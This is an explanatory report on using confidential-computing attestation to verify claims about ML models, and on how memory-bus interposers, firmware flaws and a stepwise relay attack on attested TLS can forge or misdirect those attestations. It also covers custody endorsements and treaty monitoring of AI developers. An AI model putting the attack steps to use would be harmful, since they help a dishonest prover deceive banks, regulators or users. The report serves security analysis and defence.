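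Once the company can forge quotes, the bank has no reason to believe any property reported under that manufacturer's key, even if it is true. The bank also cannot tell the genuine quotes from the forged ones afterwards, because they look the same.

Damage from a stolen key can spread further than damage from a false measurement. A stolen key works on any computer, and its holder can copy or sell it, while a false measurement requires a compromised machine that is running when the company asks for the quote. Intel can revoke a key if it learns that the key has leaked. DDRop leaks no key, so Intel would have to find out which genuine machine had an interposer in it.

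The bank's check is only as secure as the weakest machine it accepts, however well the company protects its main data centre. If the bank accepts a quote from any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, wherever it is and whoever owns it, the company can choose whichever is easiest to attack, such as a second-hand server bought only for its key. The company can then attribute all its results to that server and train its models somewhere else.

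Some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that shows a trusted attestation status, as Chuang and colleagues point out. The researchers attacked one such ecosystem through BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected.

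A bank could reject processors that use DDR4 memory, which would exclude keys that WireTap obtained but not those from TEE.fail. To exclude both, it would have to accept only particular machines whose holders are known, such as those with a custody endorsement.

### Do leaks of the model and data matter?

In Laminator's adversary model, leaks of attestation keys harm the verifier, but leaks of the model or data do not. The recent attacks support part of this view.

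*Skyfall*, a November 2026 attack on AMD processors, leaks data but does not by itself produce false results. When a confidential VM fails to start, some of its saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can read it. *SKYFALL* (2026) reports extracting a guest's state from SEV-SNP, and The Hacker News adds that the team recovered a disk-encryption key. Such a leak could be disastrous for a hospital that keeps patient records in a rented VM. In the credit-scoring case, however, the company already has the model and the records, and reading them again does not change the accuracy score.

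On Intel's machines, however, an attack that leaks enclave data can also leak attestation keys, because those keys are stored in enclaves. Foreshadow, WireTap and TEE.fail are all methods of reading protected memory, and researchers used them on the enclaves that held the keys. A verifier that learns of a new way to read enclave memory should check whether it works on Intel's own enclaves before concluding that it threatens only confidentiality.

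Intel also does not promise to protect these keys from someone with an interposer. Neither Laminator nor Intel accepts responsibility for this risk when the prover has physical access to the machine.

Leaks matter even more when Laminator signs answers with a software key, because TEE.fail's attack on OpenSSL recovered this kind of key from a confidential VM. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain network, without attacking Intel's quoting enclave. They used that key to obtain the master key for the whole network. Protecting the manufacturer's keys is not enough if verifiers accept results signed with a program's own key.

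A data leak can also mislead the verifier if the test set is secret. A certifier might encrypt the test questions it sends to the enclave so that the provider can't train on them. If the provider can read the enclave's memory, it can train on the questions and then get a genuine attestation of an inflated score. The view in Laminator holds when the prover already has all the data, as in the designers' examples.

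DDRop and Mior forged measurements without leaking any signing key, so a verifier must also trust the chip to record the right measurement before signing a quote. Laminator's adversary model includes this trust in its assumption that SGX's isolation and attestation work. The attacks show that this assumption can fail even when the key stays secret.

### Which flaws can a patch remove?

For a verifier, the most important difference among these attacks is whether the manufacturer can fix the weakness in machines it has already sold.

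| Attack | Access | Effect on attestation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Control of the operating system | Stolen SGX key | Microcode update and new keys |
| WireTap, 2025 | Control of the software, DDR4 interposer | Stolen SGX key | No patch from Intel |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Control of the software, DDR5 interposer | Stolen key for SGX and TDX | Microcode cannot change the encryption |
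| DDRop, 2026 | Control of the software, DDR5 interposer | False TDX measurement | Missing freshness check is probably permanent in existing chips |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | False AMD report | Firmware from December 2025 |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | False AMD report | Firmware, with the last part due in December 2026 |

Intel told Chuang and colleagues, the TEE.fail researchers, that microcode cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. The researchers therefore expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. A new generation of chips could restore encryption that varies with each write, along with checks for tampering and old data, but the researchers say that doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research.

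Intel may have slightly more room to mitigate DDRop. The memory hardware lacks a freshness check, but the false measurement also depends on how the TDX module sets up its tables. Because the module is software, Intel might be able to block this route by changing it. An attacker with the same interposer could then look for other writes to drop.

Intel offers cryptographic integrity on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This gives a verifier only limited help, because the DDRop results show that an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own VM in that mode.

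Patches work better against flaws in firmware. Because AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version, a machine with old firmware cannot sign as a patched one. For each product line, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fix for Fabricked and the version number a verifier should look for in the attestation report. AMD released fixes for its EPYC 7003 series on December 2, 2025, and for the 8004 series on December 15. A verifier that requires the fixed versions can exclude machines that are still vulnerable.

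AMD's fix for Mior comes in stages. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists firmware for the security processor dated August 12, 2026. AMD planned to send the remaining platform firmware to server makers in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Customers then need a BIOS update from their server's maker, which may take longer. The corresponding platform firmware for Skyfall was due in November.

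The credit-scoring company installs updates on its own server and may delay them, so the bank should set a minimum firmware version and a deadline, and refuse reports from older versions after the deadline. Reports from before the fix, such as one about a training run in October 2026, remain doubtful even after the company installs the update.

Applying every patch protects the bank only from known flaws. The Mior team says that the flaw it reported is unrelated to both Fabricked and its fix. Overlapping groups of researchers have published five attacks on SEV-SNP in just over a year, so a verifier should expect more.

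### Are physical attacks a fair objection?

Intel and AMD say their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks on the memory bus. Intel says it stated the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's position did not change after TEE.fail. It tells verifiers to check how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason, as does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for attacks that redirect memory addresses.

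AMD has fixed at least one flaw outside its threat model. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released a firmware update against an attack that requires physical access, and described this as defence in depth. The attack exploited a fault in firmware, which AMD could replace. A manufacturer that calls an attack out of scope therefore makes no promise about it, and whether it releases a fix may depend on how hard the fix is to make.

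Mior and related attacks are different because AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls them. AMD accepted Staleus and BreakFAST as in scope and issued security advisories for both.

Researchers answer the manufacturers by pointing to how companies sell and use the technology. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. They list other people who could get the brief physical access that DDRop needs, including contractors, anyone who handles a server in transit, and law enforcement with the power to compel access. Chuang and colleagues observe that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but that many applications use them to remove the need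 to trust the operator.

The manufacturers have a reasonable case when the company rents its machine from a large cloud provider. The provider's data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks, and the company cannot install an interposer or replace the BIOS without inside help. The provider would risk its business by helping one customer inflate an accuracy score. Someone could still bribe a technician, but the attack is much harder than in the laboratory.

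The case is much weaker when the company keeps the server in its own building. The company can then open the machine whenever it likes, work on it for months and remove the interposer before an inspector comes. A quote from such a server is still good evidence that an outsider who has broken into the company's network hasn't tampered with the server, but it is poor evidence that the company, which the bank set out to check, hasn't done so.

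## Must the verifier also trust whoever houses the machine?

Suppose the bank receives quotes from two fully patched Intel servers, one in a guarded data centre and the other on a workbench with an interposer installed. Both quotes lead back to Intel's root key and pass all the bank's checks, because an ordinary Intel or AMD quote does not show where the machine is or who can open it. An expert quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* complains of being unable to tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

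Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, say the problem arises because customers rely on a trusted cloud provider to prevent the physical attacks that chip makers' threat models exclude, but the attestation contains no information about the operator. A customer therefore can't check that a cloud provider houses the machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a working group that included people at Google began pushing for better attestation after a talk on this subject in November 2024. The effort fizzled out when several members moved on to other work.

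A dishonest prover can exploit the gap by running the approved program on a machine it can tamper with. A network attacker can also exploit it by showing a client a quote from one machine and connecting the client to another.

### Relay attacks on attested connections

Browsers and servers protect their traffic with TLS, a protocol that starts with a handshake in which the two ends agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds a quote, meant to assure the client that the other end is a particular program running in a TEE. The program ties the quote to the connection by putting a value from the handshake in the quote's user-data field.

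In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif to test seven choices of that value. ProVerif, like Tamarin, searches for attacks on a symbolic model of a protocol. None of the seven choices prevented a relay attack.

| Value in the quote | Known use |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | None listed |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
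| 3. A value that both ends compute early in the handshake | None listed |
| 4. The server's public key | None listed |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | None listed |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated specification, and a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | A draft standard at the IETF |

With the sixth method, which the products use, an attack goes like this:

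1. The attacker obtains the private key that a genuine confidential VM uses for its TLS connections.
2. A client starts a connection and sends a nonce, which the attacker intercepts and passes to the genuine VM.
3. The VM returns a fresh quote containing the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker forwards the quote and completes the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The client finds the quote valid and encrypts its data for the attacker's machine.

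Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the flaw to timing. The key that will encrypt the client's data doesn't exist yet when the VM produces its quote, so the quote can't cover that key.

The difficult first step is getting the private key, which requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*. Sardar and colleagues add that a key could be guessable if the machine generated it from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had such a flaw, returning insufficiently random values while signalling success. If the quote contains only a nonce, the attacker doesn't need the key.

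Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, published an advisory on the flaw in March 2026. The flaw became CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel machines. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* also lists Meta's Private Processing, Contrast and the consortium's proof of concept as vulnerable. Meta uses Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

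Severity scores are poor evidence that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Sardar and colleagues draw that conclusion, pointing out that the TEE.fail attack has no score and Fabricked has only 5.9. But TEE.fail has no score because it has no CVE entry, and an attacker who can carry it out can forge quotes.

### How vendors responded

In July 2026 the consortium's project archived its vulnerable code, and one affected IETF draft was withdrawn. Privasys, another affected vendor, switched in September to attesting after the handshake, when the program can include a value derived from the connection's shared secret. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* proposes this remedy, whose formal analysis was still under way in April 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which instead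 attests that the server's key share for the current connection came from inside the TEE. TLSLatch holds back outgoing data until the client's check succeeds, and it works with existing applications unchanged.

Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, recommends attesting first and then giving a shared secret only to VMs that pass. Both ends use the secret to set up their connection, so a machine without it cannot connect. This stops a relay by an attacker who has no valid quote, but a machine that can forge a quote would still receive the secret.

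In early September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's entry for CVE-2026-100835 (2026) described how Contrast versions before 1.16.0 had accepted any valid report with the right measurements and patch levels, whichever machine produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and extract secrets from one TEE machine anywhere could impersonate a protected service.

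How much a relay harms the bank depends on what the quote covers. Laminator's quote for a single answer covers the answer itself, so the bank can check the answer even if it came through a relay, though the relay could still expose the applicant's record. A chat service that attests only its connection and then sends unsigned answers is more vulnerable, because after a relay the answers could come from any model.

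### Operators that sign for their machines

The most direct way to tell a verifier who physically controls a machine is a signed statement called a custody endorsement. Intel and AMD processors have unique identifiers, which appear in Intel's certificates and in AMD's attestation reports. An operator can sign the identifiers of the machines in its buildings, and the bank can refuse quotes from any other machine.

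Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes how it works:

1. The owner collects the identifier of each machine.
2. The owner signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then compares the identifier in Intel's certificate with the one in the owner's.

This also defeats many forged quotes. Intel's certificate ties a key stolen from a second-hand server to that server's identifier, which isn't on the operator's list.

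POE covers only SGX and TDX. Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, extends the same idea to AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's forthcoming TEE, using ordinary certificates. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. An operator can withdraw its endorsement without waiting for the chip maker, for instance when it sells a server.

The endorsement is only as reliable as the operator's guards and record-keeping, and it doesn't help if someone extracted the key before the server reached the data centre. Sakurai leaves that threat to the operator, who can reset the machine's keys on arrival. The verifier also has to know which operator's signature to accept. Participants in the IETF discussion of relay attacks asked how a verifier would get the legitimate identifiers.

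AMD's VLEK, a signing key that a cloud provider's chips can share, can serve a similar purpose. AMD derives the key from a seed it keeps for each registered provider, so a company with its own server room normally cannot get one. The verifier relies on the provider to install these keys only in machines the provider guards.

On Amazon's Nitro platform, Amazon designs the system, runs the machines and signs the attestation documents. A valid document therefore shows that the machine belongs to Amazon, but no separate manufacturer confirms this. Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential VM a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in a PC. At an IETF meeting, Sardar (2025) asked who owns the seed for this virtual TPM's main key and who signs the key. If Microsoft does both, the key can show that a VM runs in Azure, but only to a verifier that trusts Microsoft.

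### Witnesses from outside

With the Proof of Cloud Alliance, the verifier trusts several organisations instead of a single operator. Its members keep a signed registry that matches processor identifiers to physical locations, and nobody can delete earlier entries. To register a machine, members may visit it in person or attach radio tags that show tampering, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai objects that this is expensive and that every verifier must fetch the lists from a central database. But a false entry would require a majority of members to be dishonest or careless, while under POE one dishonest owner is enough.

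Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple says its staff take detailed images of each server's components before sealing it. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple then issues the certificate that a customer's device requires before sending any data. Since Apple designs, owns and runs these servers, the observer is the only independent party in these checks.

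### Tying the quote to a platform security chip

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the TDX quote with evidence from a TPM. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the main key of each TPM in its data centres, so a signature from one of these TPMs shows that some machine in those data centres took part in the check.

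Asking for both pieces of evidence is not enough. The credit-scoring company could run its confidential VM on a server in its basement and forward every TPM request to a server that it rents from Google. Both signatures would be genuine and would contain the bank's nonce. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. Their defence on a rented physical server has four steps:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT records hashes of the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
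2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks the nonce, both certificate chains and the key's hash. It also checks that the virtual TPM's record of how the VM started agrees with the measurements in the TDX quote.

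If the company alters the hypervisor or the virtual TPM, the registers change and the signing key stops working. If it forwards a signature made with another key, the hash in the TDX quote does not match.

Matching start-up records can't prove that everything happened on one machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. Rezabek and colleagues therefore distinguish machines by the TPM's certificate and the processor's identifier in the TDX quote. To be certain that the TPM and processor are in the same machine, it seems the verifier would also need a list matching each TPM to its processor, and the four steps do not include one. A provider could supply this list with something like POE.

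DCEA also has a simpler form for ordinary cloud VMs, where the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. No hardware seals the virtual TPM's key, so the link between the two pieces of evidence depends on the provider operating honestly. Rezabek and colleagues accept that this guarantee is weaker.

Both forms assume that:

- the provider doesn't tamper with the hardware and certifies only TPMs in its own buildings;
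- the makers of the processor and the TPM are honest;
- nobody compromised the machine before it arrived;
- the hardware has no unknown flaws.

Within those limits, the DCEA paper proves that DCEA behaves like an ideal TEE that can attest to its location, even if the attacker controls the host's software. The proof does not cover whether a provider guards its buildings.

In 500 timed runs of each operation, a signature took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. The TDX quote took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local server, and comparing the records took 0.2 seconds. The reported total of roughly 0.6 seconds fits the cloud figures. With a physical TPM and the local server, the times add up to about 1.85 seconds, which is negligible for a training run but slow for a single answer.

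Sakurai criticises DCEA for the delay and for adding the TPM, which has had security flaws of its own. Rezabek and colleagues object to schemes like POE because knowing who owns a machine reveals nothing about its hypervisor. A dishonest employee could run an altered hypervisor on a properly endorsed machine and attack the VM through side channels. The two approaches work well together, because POE identifies the owner and DCEA checks the host's software.

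The schemes differ in whom they add and in how far they have got.

| Scheme | Party the verifier adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | Included in Intel's attestation software |
| TEE Anchor | The machine's owner | Public prototype |
| AMD VLEK | The cloud provider | Available to registered cloud providers |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon, which also takes the manufacturer's role | In commercial use |
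| Azure virtual TPM | Microsoft | In commercial use |
| Proof of Cloud registry | A majority of the alliance's members | Registry software published |
| DCEA | The cloud provider and the TPM's maker | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Apple's hardware checks | Apple and its outside observer | In use on Apple's own servers |

Of the five cloud providers Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google offered what both forms of DCEA need. DCEA does not work with AMD's SEV-SNP because SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record what a VM loads after launch.

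### When the model provider owns the data centre

DCEA treats the data centre as a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with a machine. This is a good argument if the credit-scoring company rents its server from Google. It fails if the model is Google's own, because Google would then benefit from the false claim. Google would also sign the certificate for the TPM, so the custody endorsement would come from the prover itself.

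The same thing can happen with a small company. Any owner can sign an endorsement under POE, so the credit-scoring company could sign one for the server in its basement. The signature would be valid and the statement true, but the bank would learn only that the party it doesn't trust controls the machine.

Amazon also develops language models. If it attested one of them on Nitro, it would be the prover, the operator and the signer of the attestation, and the bank would have to rely on Amazon alone for everything in the quote. Amazon and Google also have an interest in what customers believe about Anthropic's models, because both have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

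A provider's endorsement of its own machines still has some use, because it keeps outsiders from passing off their hardware as the provider's. It also commits the provider to a list of machines from which a regulator can choose servers for surprise inspections. For hardware on a company's own premises, Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside body could certify the machine, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. The bank would then rely on that body and on whoever inspects the seals.

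### Monitoring AI developers

Custody matters most when the verifier is a government or treaty body that monitors AI developers. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines whether TEEs could do this monitoring. The post comes from a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, but it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

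The proposal builds on services such as Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, whose client software already checks an attestation before sending a message. An auditor could make the same check and require the attested program to do more, such as run safety filters or record how much computing each request used. The auditor would not have to read anyone's messages. Companies already sell private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to build most of the technology the proposal needs.

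Gloria Z then explains why today's products are inadequate for a treaty. The developer under audit has physical access to the chips, which makes it comparatively easy to steal keys with an interposer. A state adversary may also have had access to the data centre before the inspectors arrived, and may have intelligence services and leverage over chip makers. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers based in one country is likely unacceptable. Companies also gain little from defending a commercial product against such an adversary.

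An operator's endorsement is almost worthless when a state wants to train a model in secret, because the state can order a domestic cloud provider to sign anything. A legal order outweighs the provider's fear of losing customers. The verifier would need witnesses whom that state can't command.

Even perfect custody of the attested machines would leave computing that nobody reports. A quote covers one confidential VM, and the hypervisor can start a second one beside it without any monitoring. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of that capacity, it has

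10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that rate it would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Power meters, network meters and reruns of randomly chosen jobs could narrow the gap. An auditor could also have a processor run a quick calculation on a model's weights, which it can finish in time only if the weights are in its memory. Gloria Z thinks there is no settled design for complete accounting.

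The post nevertheless treats the security flaws as numerous but fixable. That may be right for future chips, but no patch can change the memory encryption in today's processors. A treaty that had to start with those processors would need people to guard or inspect the machines.

### Could confidential computing ever exclude the host?

Some of this criticism may rest on a standard that confidential computing could never meet. On a more modest view, the host remains a trusted party, but confidential computing makes it harder for the host to reveal its customers' data, whether by choice or under compulsion. A cloud provider that receives a court order can normally copy a customer's memory with a few commands. If the memory is encrypted, the provider has to attack its own hardware to read it, which may be more than a court will demand or a curious employee will try.

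ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly considers confidential computing a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises users who face that threat to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they can't trust. In *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a forum debate, one participant argues that physical access was always a known weakness, so new attacks don't change the threat model. Another replies that this ends open participation by strangers and "reintroduces full trust" in approved hosts.

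The industry has described its aims more ambitiously. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, a paper by the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among those a TEE may have to keep out. Customers therefore had some reason to believe that they no longer had to trust the host.

The modest view works best when the host would rather not betray its customer, because any added cost of attack then helps both of them. A dishonest model provider, by contrast, wants the attack to succeed and can spread the cost over every later false claim. The interposer that De Meulemeester and colleagues built is cheap, so a company with its own server room could recover the cost of the hardware with its first false accuracy score.

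## Who says the measuring program measures the right thing?

Suppose the credit-scoring company's server is in a guarded data centre, its operator is honest and nobody has stolen a key. The quote then reliably identifies the program that ran, but only by its hash. Nobody can tell from that 64-character string whether the script calculates a fairness figure correctly, so the bank needs someone to vouch for it.

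Take demographic parity, one of the fairness measures that Duddu and colleagues designed Laminator to attest. It compares how often a model turns down members of two groups. If M(X) = 0 means a refusal and S is the applicant's sex, then

gap = |P(M(X) = 0 | S = 0) − P(M(X) = 0 | S = 1)|

Suppose the test set has 1,000 male and 500 female applicants, and the model refuses 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The refusal rates are 30% and 40%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. A faulty script might divide both counts by all 1,500 applicants, get 20% and 13.3%, and report a gap of 6.7 points. The attestation quote would be equally valid for either figure.

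A script can also follow the formula exactly and fail to measure what the bank cares about. Suppose a second model refuses 300 men and 150 women, which is 30% of each group, so the gap is zero. But all the refused men would have defaulted, while half of the refused women would have repaid. If 350 of the 500 women are good borrowers, the model wrongly refuses 75 of them, or 21%, but none of the good male borrowers. A comparison of error rates between the groups, which Laminator can also attest, would reveal this. Whoever approves the program therefore has to judge the choice of formula as well as the code.

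### Endorsers and trusted authorities

In Laminator, an endorser approves each measuring program and a template for its claims. The template does not specify the result, so the fairness program's template would accept either 6.7 or 10. The endorser could make the template slightly stricter by including the hash of a certified test set, and the bank's software would then reject results from any other test set.

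Duddu and colleagues expect provers to write their own scripts for new properties and then get them certified. This makes new properties easy to add, but the endorser may be reviewing code from the company that would gain most from a flaw in it. A dishonest prover could hide a rule that improves the score only for a model with a certain hash. Testing the script on public data would not trigger the rule, so the endorser has to read the code.

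The prototype uses a built-in list of approved programs, so there is no endorser's certificate to forge, but every verifier needs an update for each new or corrected program. Signed certificates avoid these updates but add another key that someone could steal or misuse.

PAL\*M relies on a "trusted authority" to supply the reference values for each property. For the platform's code, Chantasantitam and colleagues have the verifier rely on Intel and Nvidia. Intel therefore decides which versions of its TDX module are good, in addition to certifying the key behind the quote. That is reasonable for Intel's own software, but the verifier gets no second opinion on that software.

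Some other body has to be the authority for the measuring scripts. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that a prover can add a script for a new property without any change by the verifier. The verifier's software can stay the same, but a new script changes the VM image and its measurement, so the verifier still needs a new reference value.

### How much code the endorsement covers

The script that computes a property may be short, but it depends on a lot of other code inside the protected environment.

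| Code inside the boundary | Laminator | PAL\*M prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Gramine, which supplies the functions that Python needs | Ubuntu 24.04.1 with version 6.8 of the Linux kernel |
| General libraries | Python and PyTorch | Python, PyTorch and Hugging Face Datasets |
| Tools for particular jobs | A custom library built on PyTorch | Unsloth for fine-tuning, AutoAWQ for quantization, lm-evaluation-harness for benchmarks |
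| Graphics processor | None | Nvidia's driver, and firmware on the H100 |

Any of this code could change the result. An endorser that signs Laminator's enclave measurement approves all of PyTorch along with the script, even if nobody on its staff has read PyTorch. The endorser will probably read the script and rely on the libraries' developers for the rest. For a language model's exam score, that means relying on the maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness, the toolkit that runs the test.

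Confidential VMs have a further gap, because programs that start after launch appear in the quote only if the image measures and reports them. PAL\*M treats the VM image as a single measured unit. An endorser would have to confirm that the measurement covers the whole of the actual image, for example that the measured kernel will not load a disk whose contents have changed.

Every update to a library or kernel also changes the measurement, so an endorser has to approve the new value. Slow approval leaves provers running software with known flaws, but an endorser that works quickly has little time to read what it approves.

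### When the approved code is wrong

A quote for differentially private training does not show that the program provides the promised privacy, and a small mistake in the program can break that guarantee. At each step, the usual algorithm calculates how each record would change the model's weights. It shortens any change longer than a limit C, averages the changes over a batch of B records and adds random noise. The noise is proportional to C/B because one record can move the average by at most that much.

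If a programmer averages the changes and then shortens the average, one extreme record can move the result by up to 2C. That is 2B times the distance that the noise should hide, or 200 times for a batch of 100 records. The program still runs and trains the model, and the quote still contains an approved measurement.

Researchers can catch such errors by auditing the trained models, and Duddu and colleagues note that bugs in privacy software have prompted audits of this kind. In its simplest form, differential privacy with strength ε guarantees that

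P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record)

An auditor trains many models, some with a certain record and some without, and tries to guess which are which. Suppose the program is supposed to guarantee ε = 1, and the auditor wrongly says "with" for 5% of the models trained without the record. The auditor should then correctly say "with" for at most 2.72 × 5%, or 13.6%, of the models trained with it. A rate of 30% over enough models would disprove the guarantee. A rate below the limit is only weak evidence that the guarantee holds, because a better method of guessing might exceed the limit.

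Evaluation code also goes wrong in simpler ways. If an attested program mislabeled a ratio as a percentage, as the Laminator paper's table of signing overheads does, the quote would still be valid and the template would accept the figure.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

The measuring program takes the model and the customers' records as inputs, so the company can publish the program's source code without revealing anything confidential. The bank could read the code, but it would also need to know that the hash in the quote belongs to that code.

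A reproducible build provides this link. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and so an identical hash. The bank can compute the reference value itself or ask someone it trusts to do so.

Most software does not build reproducibly by default. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, list timestamps, randomness, undeclared inputs and differences in the compiler among the causes. But even a whole operating system can be built reproducibly. *Beyond Yocto*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, describes TDX images that users can rebuild bit for bit. The build system compiles everything from scratch, which makes development slower than it would be with ready-made packages.

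*Reproducibility*, part of an online guide to confidential computing, ranks software by how well an outsider can trace it to its source. The last column gives the guide's examples.

| Level | What the publisher provides | Whom an outsider must trust for the link to the source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | No source | Whoever built the program | Most cloud firmware |
| Source available | Source and build instructions | Whoever built the program | Azure's OpenHCL |
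| Maintainer-signed | A signed statement that the program came from the source | The maintainer, or several maintainers not to collude | None given |
| Provenance-verified | A signed record of the source, tools and output | The automated build system | None given |
| Reproducible | A build that anyone can repeat | No builder or maintainer | Amazon's firmware |

Even at the top level, a bank must trust the compiler, because a compiler with a backdoor could produce the same bad program for everyone who used it. If the bank does not rebuild the program itself, it must also trust someone else who says they did.

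*Transparency has value*, a blog post by an engineer who worked on Google's firmware signing, doubts that projects can keep their builds reproducible for long, because updates to compilers and libraries tend to bring the differences back. The post would instead have the build service prove what it did. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes such a service:

1. A machine image with public source code starts inside a TEE.
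2. It downloads the program's source and fixes its hash before running any of it.
3. It builds the program in a sandbox.
4. The TEE attests to the image, the source's hash and the finished program.
5. The service publishes this certificate in a transparency log.

The prototype took 42 seconds to start and made builds take 14% longer, and it could build complex projects without changes to their source. But it adds another dependence on a chip manufacturer. Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge the certificate for the measuring program as well as the quote about the model. Ordinary reproducible builds avoid this dependence because the bank can repeat them on any computer.

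### Logs of approved measurements

Rebuilding the program shows which source code a hash belongs to, while a public log shows whether everyone else can see the same hash. Without a log, a company and a careless endorser could give one bank a special version of the accuracy program that nobody else could examine. If the bank accepts only measurements in the log, the company and endorser would have to publish the special version first.

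This works only if everyone sees the same log, so outsiders have to compare copies and check that nobody has removed an entry. If someone finds that the fairness script divides by the wrong number, every bank can also use the log to look up the affected measurements and discard the quotes that contain them.

Both methods let outsiders examine the code that ran, but neither shows that the code is right. They are useful only if somebody with the necessary skill examines it.

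### Firmware from cloud providers

The company can publish its own measuring program, but not the cloud provider's code. If it rents a confidential VM from Google, Google's virtual firmware runs first and loads the operating system. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial, acknowledges that Intel's data verifies the hardware but not this firmware. Google signs the reference values itself. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* sets out the check:

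1. The verifier takes the VM's launch measurement from the quote.
2. It downloads Google's signed list of measurements for that firmware and checks the signature.
3. It reads the firmware's hash from the list, downloads the firmware file with that hash, and hashes the file to confirm that they match.

This shows that the VM started with firmware that Google released. An outsider would have to analyse the machine code to learn what the firmware does, because Google publishes no source to rebuild it from. In *Open source OVMF binaries*, an exchange on Google's customer forum, a user asked whether the source was public and was told "Not currently". The user then asked whether customers must ultimately trust Google's firmware. The reply was that signed releases have at least passed Google's internal checks and are not one-off versions for a targeted attack. This release process is a useful safeguard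 against a single rogue employee, but it depends on Google never signing a special version.

In June 2026, Google's instructions still offered ordinary customers signed files without source code. That month, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, announced that Google and Apple had built open-source host software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute. They said the advances would benefit all Google Cloud customers but did not promise to release the standard firmware's source code. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of Confidential Space, Google's managed service for confidential containers, could have Intel, rather than Google, check their attestations. This option does not give customers the firmware's source code.

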